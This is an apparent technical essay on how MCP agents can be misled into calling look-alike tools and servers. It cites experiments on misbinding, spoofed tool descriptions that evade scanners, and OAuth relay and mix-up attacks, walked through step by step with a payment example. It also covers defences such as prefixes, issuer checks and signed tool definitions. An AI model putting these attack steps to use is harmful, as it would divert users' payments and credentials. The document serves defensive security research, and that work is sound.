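The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows two servers to offer tools with the same name, because its specification says only that names should be unique within one server. The specification advises hosts that combine several servers to tell their tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself for this purpose, because two servers may report the same one.

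Honest developers often give their tools the same names. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed servers from Smithery and Docker's directory. The survey found 775 name collisions among nearly 1,500 servers, 32 of which had a tool called `search`, according to tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026), a blog post that repeats its figures.

Name collisions have sent calls to the wrong server. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports connecting it to servers for GitHub and Obsidian, a note-taking program. Both servers had a tool named `get_file_contents`, and calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which returned an error about a missing repository owner name. In *CRITICAL BUG*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a responder confirmed a similar case and suggested renaming the servers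 or running only one at a time.

These look like faults in the host's software rather than bad choices by a model. The user noticed the GitHub mix-up because the two schemas differed and the call failed. A look-alike with a copied schema would have accepted the call. Four months after MCP was released, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) listed tool name conflicts among the protocol's security risks.

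### The provider misbinding experiment

Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often a model chooses an attacker's tool when it has the genuine one available. They describe what the model can see of a tool *t* as a set of attributes:

attr(*t*) = {*n*(*t*), *d*(*t*), *σ*(*t*), *m*(*t*)}

A model chooses between tools using their names, descriptions, schemas and any other metadata it receives. This information may not include a verified identity for the provider. Without one, the model can't tell a complete copy of a tool from the original.

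The experiment used one genuine server and one attacker's server. The genuine server offered a tool named `data_fetch_and_store`, which took a dataset's identifier and a destination, and fetched the dataset to that destination. The data was a harmless local sample. The researchers kept this tool fixed and varied three features of the attacker's tool:

- Its name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the genuine name.
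- Its description was unrelated, copied word for word, or reworded to add claims of authority, such as official verification or approval for business use.
- Its schema was either incompatible with the task or compatible, meaning that it accepted the same arguments as the genuine tool.

This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the attacker's tool. The researchers wrote ten requests for the same task and ran each one five times, so each model had 50 trials with each version, for a total of 3,000 trials across the five models.

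In each trial, the model chose the attacker's tool, chose the genuine tool, asked for clarification or failed to run any tool. The violation rate is the share of all trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool. The clarification rate is the share in which it asked the user or declined to choose.

Another measure, stability, shows whether a model repeats its choice. Five runs of a request give four pairs of successive runs. A pair counts as stable only if the model chose a tool in both runs and both tools came from the same provider. High stability is good only if the model chooses the right tool, because a model that always picks the attacker's tool also scores 1.

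The table shows the most informative versions. Each cell gives the violation rate and then the clarification rate, in percent. No trial failed, so the model chose the genuine tool in the remaining trials.

| Attacker's name | Attacker's description | Attacker's schema | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Unrelated | Incompatible | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
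| Copied | Copied | Incompatible | 0 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Copied | Copied | Compatible | 100 / 0 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Copied | Claims authority | Compatible | 96 / 0 | 26 / 74 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Claims authority | Compatible | 4 / 0 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

Copying a tool's name alone had almost no effect. Even when the attacker also copied the description, no model chose the look-alike if its schema didn't fit the task. With a compatible schema, the average violation rate rose from 0 to about 78%. The models' choices evidently depended on whether a tool could accept the arguments they needed to send. This offers little protection, because an attacker can copy a schema as easily as a name.

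A model choosing at random between two equivalent tools would pick the attacker's about half the time, so something else must have produced the three rates of 100%. The cause may have been the order of the tools in the list or the way the client handled duplicate names. Anbiaee and colleagues don't identify it, and they report no test with the order swapped. On another host, the same models might select the genuine tool just as consistently. The more worrying result is that GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 never prompted the user to specify which tool they meant.

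Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 94% of trials when the descriptions were identical, but in only 74% when the attacker's description claimed authority, and its violation rate rose from 6% to 26%. The unverified claims seem to have given it a reason to choose. When this version was repeated with five different wordings, Claude's violation rate again averaged about 26%.

### Different names and several attacker tools

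Banning duplicate names would not eliminate the problem. An attacker's tool with an unrelated name, a description that claimed authority and a compatible schema still deceived four of the five models at least occasionally. GPT-5.4 chose it in only 4% of trials with one unrelated name, but averaged 25% across five unrelated names, with 50 trials for each. Its rate varied widely by name and was as low as zero. DeepSeek V3 averaged 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 46% and Qwen3.7 Max 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the attacker's tool but asked for clarification in 22% of trials.

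Qwen's result in the main experiment shows how much the wording of a request can matter. Its violation rate was 20% and its stability was exactly 1, so it must have chosen the attacker's tool every time for two of the ten requests and never for the other eight. A bookkeeper who words every payment request the same way could therefore reach the wrong provider every time.

Anbiaee and colleagues also gave the attacker 3, 5 or 10 tools, again using the copied name or, where the client didn't permit duplicates, a close variant. One server can offer many tools, so the extra copies cost an attacker very little. Their effect depended on the model:

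- GPT-5.4 had never chosen a tool with a copied name, a copied description and an incompatible schema. With ten such tools, it chose one of them in 34% of trials.
- Qwen3.7 Max's violation rate rose from 40% to 100% when the name was copied, the schema compatible and the description unrelated.
- DeepSeek V3's rate in that same case fell from 28% to zero.
- Claude Sonnet 5 asked for clarification in 22% of trials with one tool that had a copied name and description but an incompatible schema. With ten, it asked in all of them.

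Claude's result shows a different kind of harm. An attacker who can't capture a payment may still be able to delay every payment by triggering a question to the user, and a busy user will soon want to stop answering.

The experiment covered only one task, with harmless data, and a model might be more careful when money is involved. The researchers warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the models' safety. The samples were also small. By the researchers' statistical method, a model that never chose the attacker's tool in 50 trials could still choose it up to about 7% of the time. The underlying weakness will carry over to other tasks and hosts because it comes from information missing from the tool list, but the exact rates probably won't.

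### Copied names in products, and server prefixes

Commercial products have failed similar tests. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI set-up with GPT-4.1, and Cursor. One attack used a tool with almost the same name as a genuine one, and another used a server that copied a trusted server's name. Both succeeded in all 15 attempts on all three products.

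The researchers then added two defences, one using a second model to judge each tool call and the other using a set of rules. Neither reduced the success rate of the copied tool name on Claude Desktop or Cursor. On the OpenAI set-up, the judge reduced it to 40% and the rules reduced it to 67%. The rules also stopped every copied server name on the OpenAI set-up, but none on Claude Desktop or Cursor.

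These results are weaker evidence about names than the misbinding experiment, because Yang and colleagues didn't vary the name, description and schema separately. In the server-name test, a malicious tool's description also told the model to prefer it for a particular file. Cursor also used the tool for a different file, so the instruction can't fully explain the choice, but the test doesn't show how much the copied name contributed.

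The usual remedy for matching names is a prefix. In the payment example, it would work like this:

1. The host collects the two `send_payment` tools and renames them `acmepay_send_payment` and `acme-pay_send_payment`.
2. The model chooses one and writes its full name.
3. The host looks up which server that name belongs to.
4. It removes the prefix and sends the call to that server.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI adopted a consistent format of this kind in April 2026, according to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026). Prefixes are optional in Agno, a toolkit for building agents, but its developers recommend them for anyone using several servers (*Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments*, Agno, 2025).

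A prefix prevents mix-ups like the one that sent Obsidian's calls to GitHub, and it lets the host record which server handled a payment. But the model still has to choose the prefix that matches the user's request. Yang and colleagues found Cursor choosing between two tools with identical descriptions, `mcp_check_compute` and `mcp_mali_compute_`. Its explanation, when they asked for one, was that the choice was arbitrary. A model's explanation of its own choice isn't reliable evidence, but the descriptions gave no basis for preferring either tool.

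A prefix is also only as trustworthy as its source. If the host takes the prefix from the name a server reports, the look-alike can report "acmepay". If the host uses a label from its settings, the person or agent who added the server typed that label and may have copied it from the attacker's installation instructions. Even an honest label for the look-alike might differ from the genuine one by only a hyphen, which MCP permits in tool names.

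Anbiaee and colleagues didn't test prefixes. A look-alike's prefixed name would be neither identical to AcmePay's nor unrelated to it, so we can't tell from their figures how much a prefix would help. A prefix would at least give the model two different names to compare.

### Descriptions that scanners and people accept

The look-alike in the payment example copies AcmePay's description, but an attacker can also write a more attractive one. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) tests how well this works. Dai, Sun and Tao used software to refine the descriptions of malicious tools, then offered each one to an agent alongside the genuine tool and several others. They prepared the descriptions using one model and tested them on four more, so an attacker would not need access to the victim's agent.

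On average, those four models chose the malicious tool in 82% of cases when they had ten tools to choose from and in 80% when they had twenty. The highest rate was 92.13%, for GPT-5 on one of the two sets of tasks. In a separate test with the model used for preparation, the agent chose the malicious tool in about 76% of cases even when three genuine tools could have done the task.

Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. The open model Llama 3.3 chose the correct tool in 81.7% of cases when given a list of ten, and in 62.5% when given a list of forty. A firm that connects many servers can therefore expect more wrong choices.

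Scanning the descriptions did little to stop the attack. The best of five detectors that Dai and colleagues tried flagged 4.25% of the malicious descriptions in one set and 6.36% in the other. Three of the five flagged every example of an older attack that marked its description as important with a conspicuous tag. A sixth detector, designed to find instructions planted in text, flagged all the harmless descriptions as well. Tool descriptions normally tell an agent what to do and when, so they resemble planted instructions.

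A scanner that reads only descriptions cannot distinguish an exact copy from the original. It would need information from outside the text, such as who signed the definition.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people could do better, using 20 participants and 20 sets of descriptions. Each set contained one genuine description and five malicious ones produced by different methods, and five people ranked its descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The genuine descriptions averaged 4.03 and the researchers' own malicious ones averaged 4.00. People were significantly more suspicious of two older kinds of attack, which used the conspicuous tag or phrases such as "always choose this tool" and averaged 2.57 and 2.68.

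With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference. They also ranked descriptions rather than approving calls, didn't see a server's address or a payment's details, and had no money at stake. But the result suggests that displaying a tool's description won't help a user recognise a well-written fake.

### What the user can confirm

Better models may ask more questions when they can't distinguish two tools. Claude Sonnet 5 already did so in nearly all trials where one tool was a complete copy of the other. This is much better than sending a payment without comment, because a bookkeeper who knows that the firm uses only one payment service may realize something is wrong when asked about two.

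But asking the bookkeeper which tool to use doesn't give the model a way to tell them apart. The model can explain that it has found two tools named `send_payment` and repeat their descriptions. If the bookkeeper replies that the payment should go through AcmePay, the model still can't tell which tool is AcmePay's, because both descriptions mention AcmePay. Anbiaee and colleagues write that caution by the model can reduce silent mistakes but doesn't tie a tool to its provider. Trying both tools isn't a safe test either, because the look-alike can return a convincing receipt.

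Many hosts also ask the user for approval before a call, whether or not the model is uncertain. Dai and colleagues show an approval prompt from Cline, a coding agent, that displays the server's label, the tool's name and its description. The description in their example contains a blunt command to choose the tool, and a user could plausibly notice the command and reject the call. In the payment example, the same prompt would show the familiar name `send_payment` and AcmePay's own description.

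Showing the user the arguments too, as the MCP specification recommends, may help them spot a wrong account number from a false ledger. But when the false service is the payment tool itself, the amount, account and invoice number are all correct, so the user approves the payment and the host sends the instructions to the wrong server.

The prompt would be more useful if it showed the domain the host was about to send the call to, because the look-alike can't change that by rewriting its description. The bookkeeper could still overlook the hyphen, so it would be better for the host to compare the domain with a recorded one, as a password manager does, and warn the user only if they differed.

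### Naming the provider

A user can also name the company, by writing "pay this through AcmePay" instead of "pay this invoice". Half of the ten requests in the misbinding experiment similarly emphasised the intended provider or the trusted destination. Anbiaee and colleagues don't report results for those requests separately. But when the attacker's tool had a copied name and description and a compatible schema, three models chose it in all 50 trials, including the 25 that used those requests.

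Naming a provider might still help when the tool's name, description or schema identifies its provider. The genuine tool's didn't, so the models had nothing to match with the user's words. A prefix such as `acmepay` would give them something to match, but they would still be comparing text and might accept `acme-pay` as well.

A host can apply the user's choice more reliably in code. The administrator records that "AcmePay" means mcp.acmepay.example. When the bookkeeper selects AcmePay for a payment, the host removes every other server's payment tools before it gives the list to the model. The model never reads the look-alike's description, so the description can't influence its choice. Running one server at a time, as the responder on Cursor's forum suggested, has a similar effect but prevents the agent from using the ledger, email and payment services together.

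Rostamzadeh and colleagues treat the registry as the first defence against copied names. A registry can refuse to list an impostor, but it lacks information about which servers a user has connected and which provider the user means. The host has that information and is the last place where software can block the call before it is sent.

Such a rule requires someone to record each provider's correct address and prevents the agent from switching to a new payment service it finds on its own. Most firms would probably welcome that restriction for payments.

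## Access tokens: what they prove to the service and to the agent

Even when the host has picked the right `send_payment`, AcmePay must verify that the caller is allowed to spend the firm's money. The host shows this with an access token, a credential that it attaches to each request. The firm also needs proof that the server receiving the request is AcmePay's. Most current work on agent identity deals only with what the service can learn about the agent.

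### Work on identifying agents

Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the IETF, lets agents and other automated programs sign their web requests. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain, and websites use the key to verify who sent a signed request. As with a passkey, the signature covers the website's domain, so a look-alike can't relay the request to AcmePay. But the look-alike can verify the signature as easily as AcmePay can, and the agent learns nothing about who runs the site.

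In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also started with verifying the agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should identify their agents, how an agent can prove its authority for an action, and how to link that action to a person who approved it. They planned to study agents inside companies first and outside agents from untrusted sources later. They also proposed tracking where an agent's input came from, which was the closest they came to checking a service. Such a record could help the firm trace a false receipt to the look-alike's server afterwards, but it wouldn't show beforehand that the server was false.

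NIST received more than 600 responses. In October, it followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as a separate, accountable identity with minimal, temporary access and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet all ten. Its demonstrations and practice guide are still to come, and the programme for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the project as planned. NIST (2026) did finalise guidelines in September on preventing attackers from obtaining tokens.

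Giving a token narrow, short-lived permissions can limit the damage if a look-alike service steals it, because the thief can do less with it and has less time to use it. These limits don't help the host decide whether to send the token to a service.

### How the host gets a token

MCP uses OAuth for remote servers that require a login. OAuth separates the service from the authorization server, which signs users in, asks for their consent and issues tokens. AcmePay may run its own authorization server or pay an identity company to do so. Suppose it runs one at login.acmepay.example. Under the July 2026 rules from Model Context Protocol, the firm's host gets its first token like this:

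1. The host sends a request without a token to mcp.acmepay.example. The server refuses it and directs the host to a metadata document, which names login.acmepay.example as its authorization server.
2. The host fetches the authorization server's own metadata. This contains the server's identifier, called the issuer, and the addresses for the remaining steps.
3. The host identifies itself to the authorization server.
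4. The host opens the bookkeeper's browser at the authorization server. The request specifies mcp.acmepay.example as the server the token is for.
5. The bookkeeper signs in and agrees to let the host make payments. The authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a code.
6. The host sends the code to the authorization server and receives an access token in return.
7. The host attaches the token to every request to mcp.acmepay.example, which verifies that the token is valid and that it is the token's intended recipient.

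The code passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. The host therefore creates a random secret before it opens the browser and sends only a hash of it, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse. The host reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so someone who stole only the code can't use it.

Hosts and services have often had no earlier contact, which makes identification awkward. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, a host should use credentials from an earlier registration if it has them. Otherwise, the preferred method is for the host's maker to publish a document containing the host's name and the return addresses it accepts. The document's web address is then the host's identifier with every authorization server. An older method, in which the host registers automatically and gets a new identifier from each authorization server, remains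 only for compatibility.

A valid token therefore shows AcmePay that a user approved access for a host with a particular identifier. For desktop hosts, the identifier is fairly weak evidence because it is a public address. Another program on the bookkeeper's computer could present it and wait for the code at a local return address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the published document can't prevent this by itself.

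The token also doesn't identify the agent. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) gives the example of two hundred agents that sit behind one host and share its identity. Tigera sells software that gives agents separate identities, but the problem is real. If one agent starts making strange payments, AcmePay can see which host sent them but may have to ask the firm which agent was responsible.

### Resource indicators: a token for one server

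An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. This gives the operator of mcp.acme-pay.example a way to attack without building a login page, because the look-alike's metadata can name AcmePay's real authorization server. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, describe an attack of this type. If nothing tied tokens to a particular server, it would go like this in the payment example:

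1. The host connects to mcp.acme-pay.example, which names login.acmepay.example as its authorization server and asks for permission to make payments.
2. The browser opens AcmePay's genuine login page, where the bookkeeper signs in and approves the request.
3. AcmePay's authorization server issues a token that allows payments.
4. The host sends the token to mcp.acme-pay.example, the server it was trying to call.
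5. The operator presents the token to the real AcmePay and takes the firm's money.

Even on close inspection, the bookkeeper would find nothing wrong with the login page, and a passkey would work normally, because the page really is on AcmePay's domain. The host is also supposed to request the permissions that the server specifies, so the look-alike effectively determines which permissions appear on AcmePay's page for the bookkeeper to approve.

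The remedy is a resource indicator, the address in step 4 of the normal login that identifies the server the token is for. The host must include it when asking for consent and again when exchanging the code, a requirement Tigera dates to MCP's June 2025 revision. In this attack, the host would request a token for mcp.acme-pay.example. AcmePay's authorization server can refuse because AcmePay has no server at that address. If the authorization server issues the token anyway, the real mcp.acmepay.example must reject it because it was meant for a different server.

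The look-alike can't avoid this by putting AcmePay's address in its own metadata. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* requires the host to reject a metadata document whose server address doesn't exactly match the one the host is using.

Resource indicators work only if the host sends them, the authorization server restricts the token accordingly, and the real service checks that restriction. MCP requires hosts to send the indicator even to an authorization server that doesn't support it, and such a server may ignore it and issue an unrestricted token. A strict MCP server should refuse that token, but the attacker could try it on AcmePay's ordinary API, which doesn't have to follow MCP's rules. The host can't reliably detect the missing restriction, because OAuth clients aren't expected to understand a token's contents.

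McGuinness and Hanson propose that the authorization server state, alongside each token, which service the token is valid for. The host could then compare that with its request before sending the token. Their March 2026 draft was an individual proposal, due to expire in September unless they renewed it. The proposal would also require new software on authorization servers, including those that don't yet support resource indicators.

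An authorization server can also publish a list of the services for which it issues tokens. The IETF standard recommends comparing this list with the services' own metadata where both exist. AcmePay has one MCP server, so its list would be short, and a host could detect that mcp.acme-pay.example wasn't on it. Such a list is unusual in OAuth because it gives the agent evidence about the service from the authorization server. McGuinness and Hanson object that these lists become impractical for large providers with many addresses, but this shouldn't stop a small payment company from publishing one.

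MCP also forbids a server from passing the host's token to another service. If AcmePay's server has to contact a bank to complete the payment, it must use a separate token issued by the bank's authorization server. Otherwise the bank would have to accept tokens meant for AcmePay, and a token's stated recipient would no longer limit where the token could be used.

### The mix-up attack and the issuer check

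An attacker who runs an authorization server can try to steal a code that AcmePay issues. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett call this a mix-up attack in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, because the client mistakes one authorization server's response for another's. A client that uses only one authorization server isn't vulnerable. In traditional OAuth, thousands of apps often relied on one identity provider, but a single MCP host may use a dozen authorization servers, including some it discovered that day.

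Lauber, in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*, traces the attack step by step and shows why nobody involved need notice it. Suppose the firm's host has connected to both AcmePay and the look-alike, which has its own authorization server at login.acme-pay.example. Without an issuer check, the attack would go like this:

1. The host begins a login to the look-alike. It records login.acme-pay.example as the authorization server and opens the browser there.
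2. That server immediately redirects the browser to login.acmepay.example. The new request uses the host's identifier and hashed secret, but asks for a token for the real mcp.acmepay.example.
3. The bookkeeper sees AcmePay's genuine page and approves. If the bookkeeper has approved this host before, AcmePay may not ask again.
4. AcmePay sends a code to the host at its usual return address.
5. The host looks up its record of the login and sends the code to login.acme-pay.example, together with the secret.
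6. The operator exchanges both at the real AcmePay for a token.

The operator now has a token that AcmePay's server will accept. The resource indicator doesn't prevent this, because the operator asked for a token for the right server, and neither does the secret, because the host handed it over. The look-alike can then return a token of its own to the host, so the login appears to have worked.

Since July 2026, MCP has required hosts to check where a response came from whenever it contains an issuer. AcmePay's response in step 4 would contain the issuer https://login.acmepay.example, but the host recorded https://login.acme-pay.example when the login began. The host must compare the two character by character. Because they differ, it must discard the code without sending it to anyone. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett cite a formal proof that this check is effective against mix-up attacks.

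The host can make this comparison only if AcmePay's authorization server includes its issuer in the response, which MCP recommends but doesn't require. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a host rejects a response without an issuer only if the authorization server it recorded had advertised that it would include one. In a mix-up, the recorded server is the attacker's, and the attacker has no reason to advertise this. Even a careful host therefore can't fully protect a customer of an authorization server that omits the issuer. A future revision of MCP is expected to make the issuer mandatory, but AcmePay has little excuse to wait, since OAuth specialists have known about mix-ups since 2016.

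Hosts could instead use a different return address for each authorization server. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) rejects this option for MCP because a host's published document is fixed and can't list a return address for every authorization server the host might encounter. Separate addresses also work only if the host checks that a response arrived at the address for the login it started.

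According to Model Context Protocol, the issuer check gives no protection if the expected issuer came from an unvalidated source. Suppose login.acme-pay.example publishes metadata that lists AcmePay's issuer but its own address for exchanging codes. The host would record AcmePay's issuer, find that it matched the response, and still send the code to the attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) therefore requires the host to reject a metadata document if its issuer differs from the one used to find it.

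Agent services on the web can get this wrong when they let outsiders contribute tools. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who adds malicious tools to such a service and uses them to capture a victim's code for an honest tool. The attacker can then connect the victim's account to the attacker's own profile on the service. In the payment example, the attacker's agent could pay from the firm's AcmePay account.

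Würtele and colleagues accept the issuer check as a defence against this only under certain conditions, including that the service uses the issuer to look up the authorization server's other addresses. A service that uses the metadata only to fill in a settings form remains vulnerable, because nothing links the address that receives the code to the issuer the service checked.

All of these techniques already existed in OAuth. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July revision mostly clarifies how established practices apply to MCP. In the payment example, these techniques should prevent a token for one server from working at another and keep the host from mistaking AcmePay's answer for the look-alike's.

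### A correct login to the wrong company

Validated metadata shows only that an authorization server is using its own name. The operator of the look-alike can satisfy every rule by using login.acme-pay.example openly:

1. The server at mcp.acme-pay.example names login.acme-pay.example as its authorization server.
2. The host fetches the metadata, finds the correct issuer in it and records it.
3. The browser shows a copy of AcmePay's login page, and the bookkeeper approves the request.
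4. The response contains the issuer that the host recorded.
5. The host receives a token for mcp.acme-pay.example and sends it there with the payment details.

The token doesn't work at the real AcmePay, but the look-alike's operator doesn't need it to, because the operator already has the payment details and can reply with a false receipt. Both sides have followed OAuth correctly, and the token has proved to the look-alike that the caller is its own legitimate customer.

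The false login page can also ask for the bookkeeper's AcmePay password. To reduce this risk, the IETF standard recommends clear notices, a visible domain name, password managers and login methods that resist phishing, but states that these measures don't eliminate the risk. It doesn't specify how a client should determine the right authorization server in every case, and assumes that the client has some way to do so.

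The look-alike's operator could skip the login, since authorization is optional in MCP. A payment service that doesn't identify the account it should charge should look suspicious, and a host could refuse to send payments to any server that doesn't require a token. However, the operator could satisfy that rule by adding a login.

These rules don't cover local servers. Under Model Context Protocol, they should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the host or operating system passes to the program when it starts. If AcmePay offered a local server, the firm might paste a secret AcmePay key into the host's settings. A malicious program posing as that server would receive the key when it started and could use it at the real AcmePay. The program wouldn't have to request a token, so no authorization server could restrict where the credential worked.

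Registering in advance lets the host check whether a service has changed its authorization server. Suppose the firm registers its host with AcmePay, using an address from their contract. The host stores the resulting credentials under the issuer https://login.acmepay.example and must not use them with any other authorization server. If mcp.acmepay.example later names a different one, the host should report an error. The error could reveal that an attacker has altered AcmePay's metadata, although it would also appear if AcmePay had legitimately changed identity companies. A host that identifies itself with a published document gets no such warning, because its identifier works with every authorization server. This makes it easier to connect to an unfamiliar service, but it also removes an obstacle that might have prompted someone to investigate.

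An administrator can get similar protection by adding the expected issuer to the company's allowlist, next to the server's address. The host would then check the issuer against the one the firm got from AcmePay, instead of one the server had just supplied. It would refuse login.acme-pay.example before opening the browser, so the bookkeeper would never see the fake page. But even with the right issuer, the token doesn't cover the name, description and schema that led the model to choose the tool, though some proposals would use OAuth to help sign those too.

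## Signed tool definitions and admission checks

MCP gives AcmePay no standard way to sign the tool definition that the model reads. *MCP-38* recommends that server operators sign their tool definitions. Several designs would do this, or would sign a statement about the server instead. They share a basic procedure:

1. The provider writes a document about its service and signs it with a private key.
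2. The host fetches the document before the model can call the service's tools, and ideally before the model sees them.
3. The host looks up the signer's public key in its trust root and verifies the signature.
4. If the check fails, the host hides the tools or refuses the connection.

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs may write the same JSON document with different field order or spacing. The signer and the host therefore convert the document to a canonical form before signing or checking it, for example with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces.

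Anyone can copy a public document together with its signature. How well a design protects against look-alikes therefore depends largely on whether the signature covers the service's address.

### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP in which providers sign the tool definitions themselves. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, designed it to prevent both impersonation and rug pulls. In the payment example, it would work like this:

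1. AcmePay creates a key pair. Hosts receive the public key with their own software, from a trusted key registry or through a certificate authority.
2. AcmePay writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. It signs the whole definition.
3. The firm's host verifies the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the host can hide the tool, display a warning or block calls to it.
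4. The user approves the tool, and the host stores its version, its permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. When the host receives the definition again, it compares the new copy with its record.

If the version number is higher, the host asks the user for approval again. If the version is the same but the hash differs, the host logs possible tampering and asks the user again. A host could reasonably refuse the tool instead, because the bookkeeper has no way to judge an altered definition. Bhatt and colleagues let each host decide what to do with an older version. Its signature is still valid, even if AcmePay replaced that version to fix a security flaw.

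The definition can also include a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the responses it returns. Any change to the contract would then require a new version and a new approval, though a service can change its behaviour without changing the contract or the definition.

A look-alike may not need to forge AcmePay's signature to impersonate it. Bhatt and colleagues argue that impersonation becomes computationally infeasible because an attacker can't forge the signature, but the fields they list for the signed definition don't include the server's address. The look-alike could therefore serve AcmePay's entire definition, signature included, from mcp.acme-pay.example, and the signature would be valid because AcmePay signed that text. To prevent this, AcmePay would have to include its endpoint in the definition, and the host would have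 to compare that endpoint with the address it was using.

In another version of ETDI, an OAuth identity provider issues a signed token that identifies the tool and its version. The host accepts tokens only from providers it trusts, and those providers can later revoke the tokens. The token would also need to cover the tool's address, since a look-alike could copy both the token and the tool definition.

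Bhatt and colleagues would also add a policy engine, a program that permits or denies each call according to written rules. The rules could depend on the time, the user's department or the tools the agent has already called. For example, a firm could block an approved payment tool outside office hours.

ETDI is still a proposal. Bhatt and colleagues published prototype code but didn't measure its speed or test it against attacks. They expect adoption to be difficult, because providers would have to manage keys, hosts would need new approval screens, and neither side gains much until the other takes part.

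### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere wanted Enclawed's agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it every tool those servers might offer, such as one that deletes all the user's mail. The resulting system, Attested Tool-Server Admission, uses a signed document to identify the server and a list kept by the host to limit which of the server's tools the agent may call.

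AcmePay would publish the document on the same domain as its MCP server, at the fixed path `/.well-known/mcp-attestation`. It might look like this:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.acmepay.payments",
  "publisher": "AcmePay",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "restricted",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.acmepay.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "acmepay-2026",
  "signature": "(signature over the other fields)"
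}
```

The clearance is the highest level of sensitive data that the server may handle. Metere's default scale has six levels, from 0 for public data to 5 for the most closely guarded. If the host requires level *r* for a task, a server with level *s* qualifies when rank(*s*) ≥ rank(*r*). Hospitals, banks and governments can use their own names for the levels.

For each key in the trust root, the host also records which levels the key may vouch for and, optionally, an expiry date. It makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

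1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a key identifier and a signature.
3. The key identifier is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key may vouch for the level the document claims.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The server's level is high enough for the task.
8. If the document lists any host names, the server's host name is among them.

The fifth check prevents a signer from giving its own server a higher level than the firm allows. If the firm trusts a company's key only for internal data, the company can still sign a document claiming a higher level. The signature will be valid, but the host will refuse the server.

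Enclawed comes in two versions. The strict version refuses a server that fails a check, while the open version gives a warning and lets the host continue if the host explicitly chooses to. Both record the decision in a log designed to reveal later alterations.

### The look-alike at the admission check

Suppose the firm has AcmePay's genuine key in its trust root, with permission to vouch for restricted data, and requires that level for payments. An administrator has entered mcp.acme-pay.example in the host's settings by mistake. The strict version would treat the look-alike as follows:

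| What the look-alike publishes | Result |
|---|---|
| No document | The host refuses because it has nothing to check |
| A document naming AcmePay, without a signature | Refused at check 2 |
| A document signed with its own key, under its own key identifier | Refused at check 3 |
| A document signed with its own key, under AcmePay's key identifier | Refused at check 6 |
| An exact copy of AcmePay's signed document | Refused at check 8 |
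| AcmePay's document with the hyphenated host name added | Refused at check 6 |
| An exact copy, if AcmePay had left out the list of host names | Admitted |

The last row matters because the list of host names is optional. Metere recommends including one, and adversarial testing of an earlier version revealed a weakness in this part of the design. But a correct host must admit the first example in the proposed conformance tests, which has an empty list. Where a document has no host names, Metere expects other safeguards, such as mutual TLS inside a private network. The firm shares no such network with AcmePay, so its host should refuse any payment server whose document doesn't list host names.

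### Closed tool lists and Metere's tests

The host also keeps a record for each server it may use, with the endpoint, the required level and a closed list of permitted tools. Before every call, the host checks that the endpoint has a record and that the tool's exact name is on the list, then repeats the clearance check. The firm might permit `send_payment` and `get_receipt` but leave out a tool that changes the account's bank details.

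A record with AcmePay's correct address blocks calls to the look-alike, as any allowlist would. The signed document is useful when the record is wrong, as in the table above, because it gives the host evidence that doesn't depend on the administrator having copied the address correctly.

The list limits which tools the agent can call, but the model may still read an admitted server's descriptions of tools that aren't on the list. A malicious instruction in one of them could influence how the agent uses a permitted tool. The signed document doesn't cover tool descriptions, so a server can rewrite them without a new signature.

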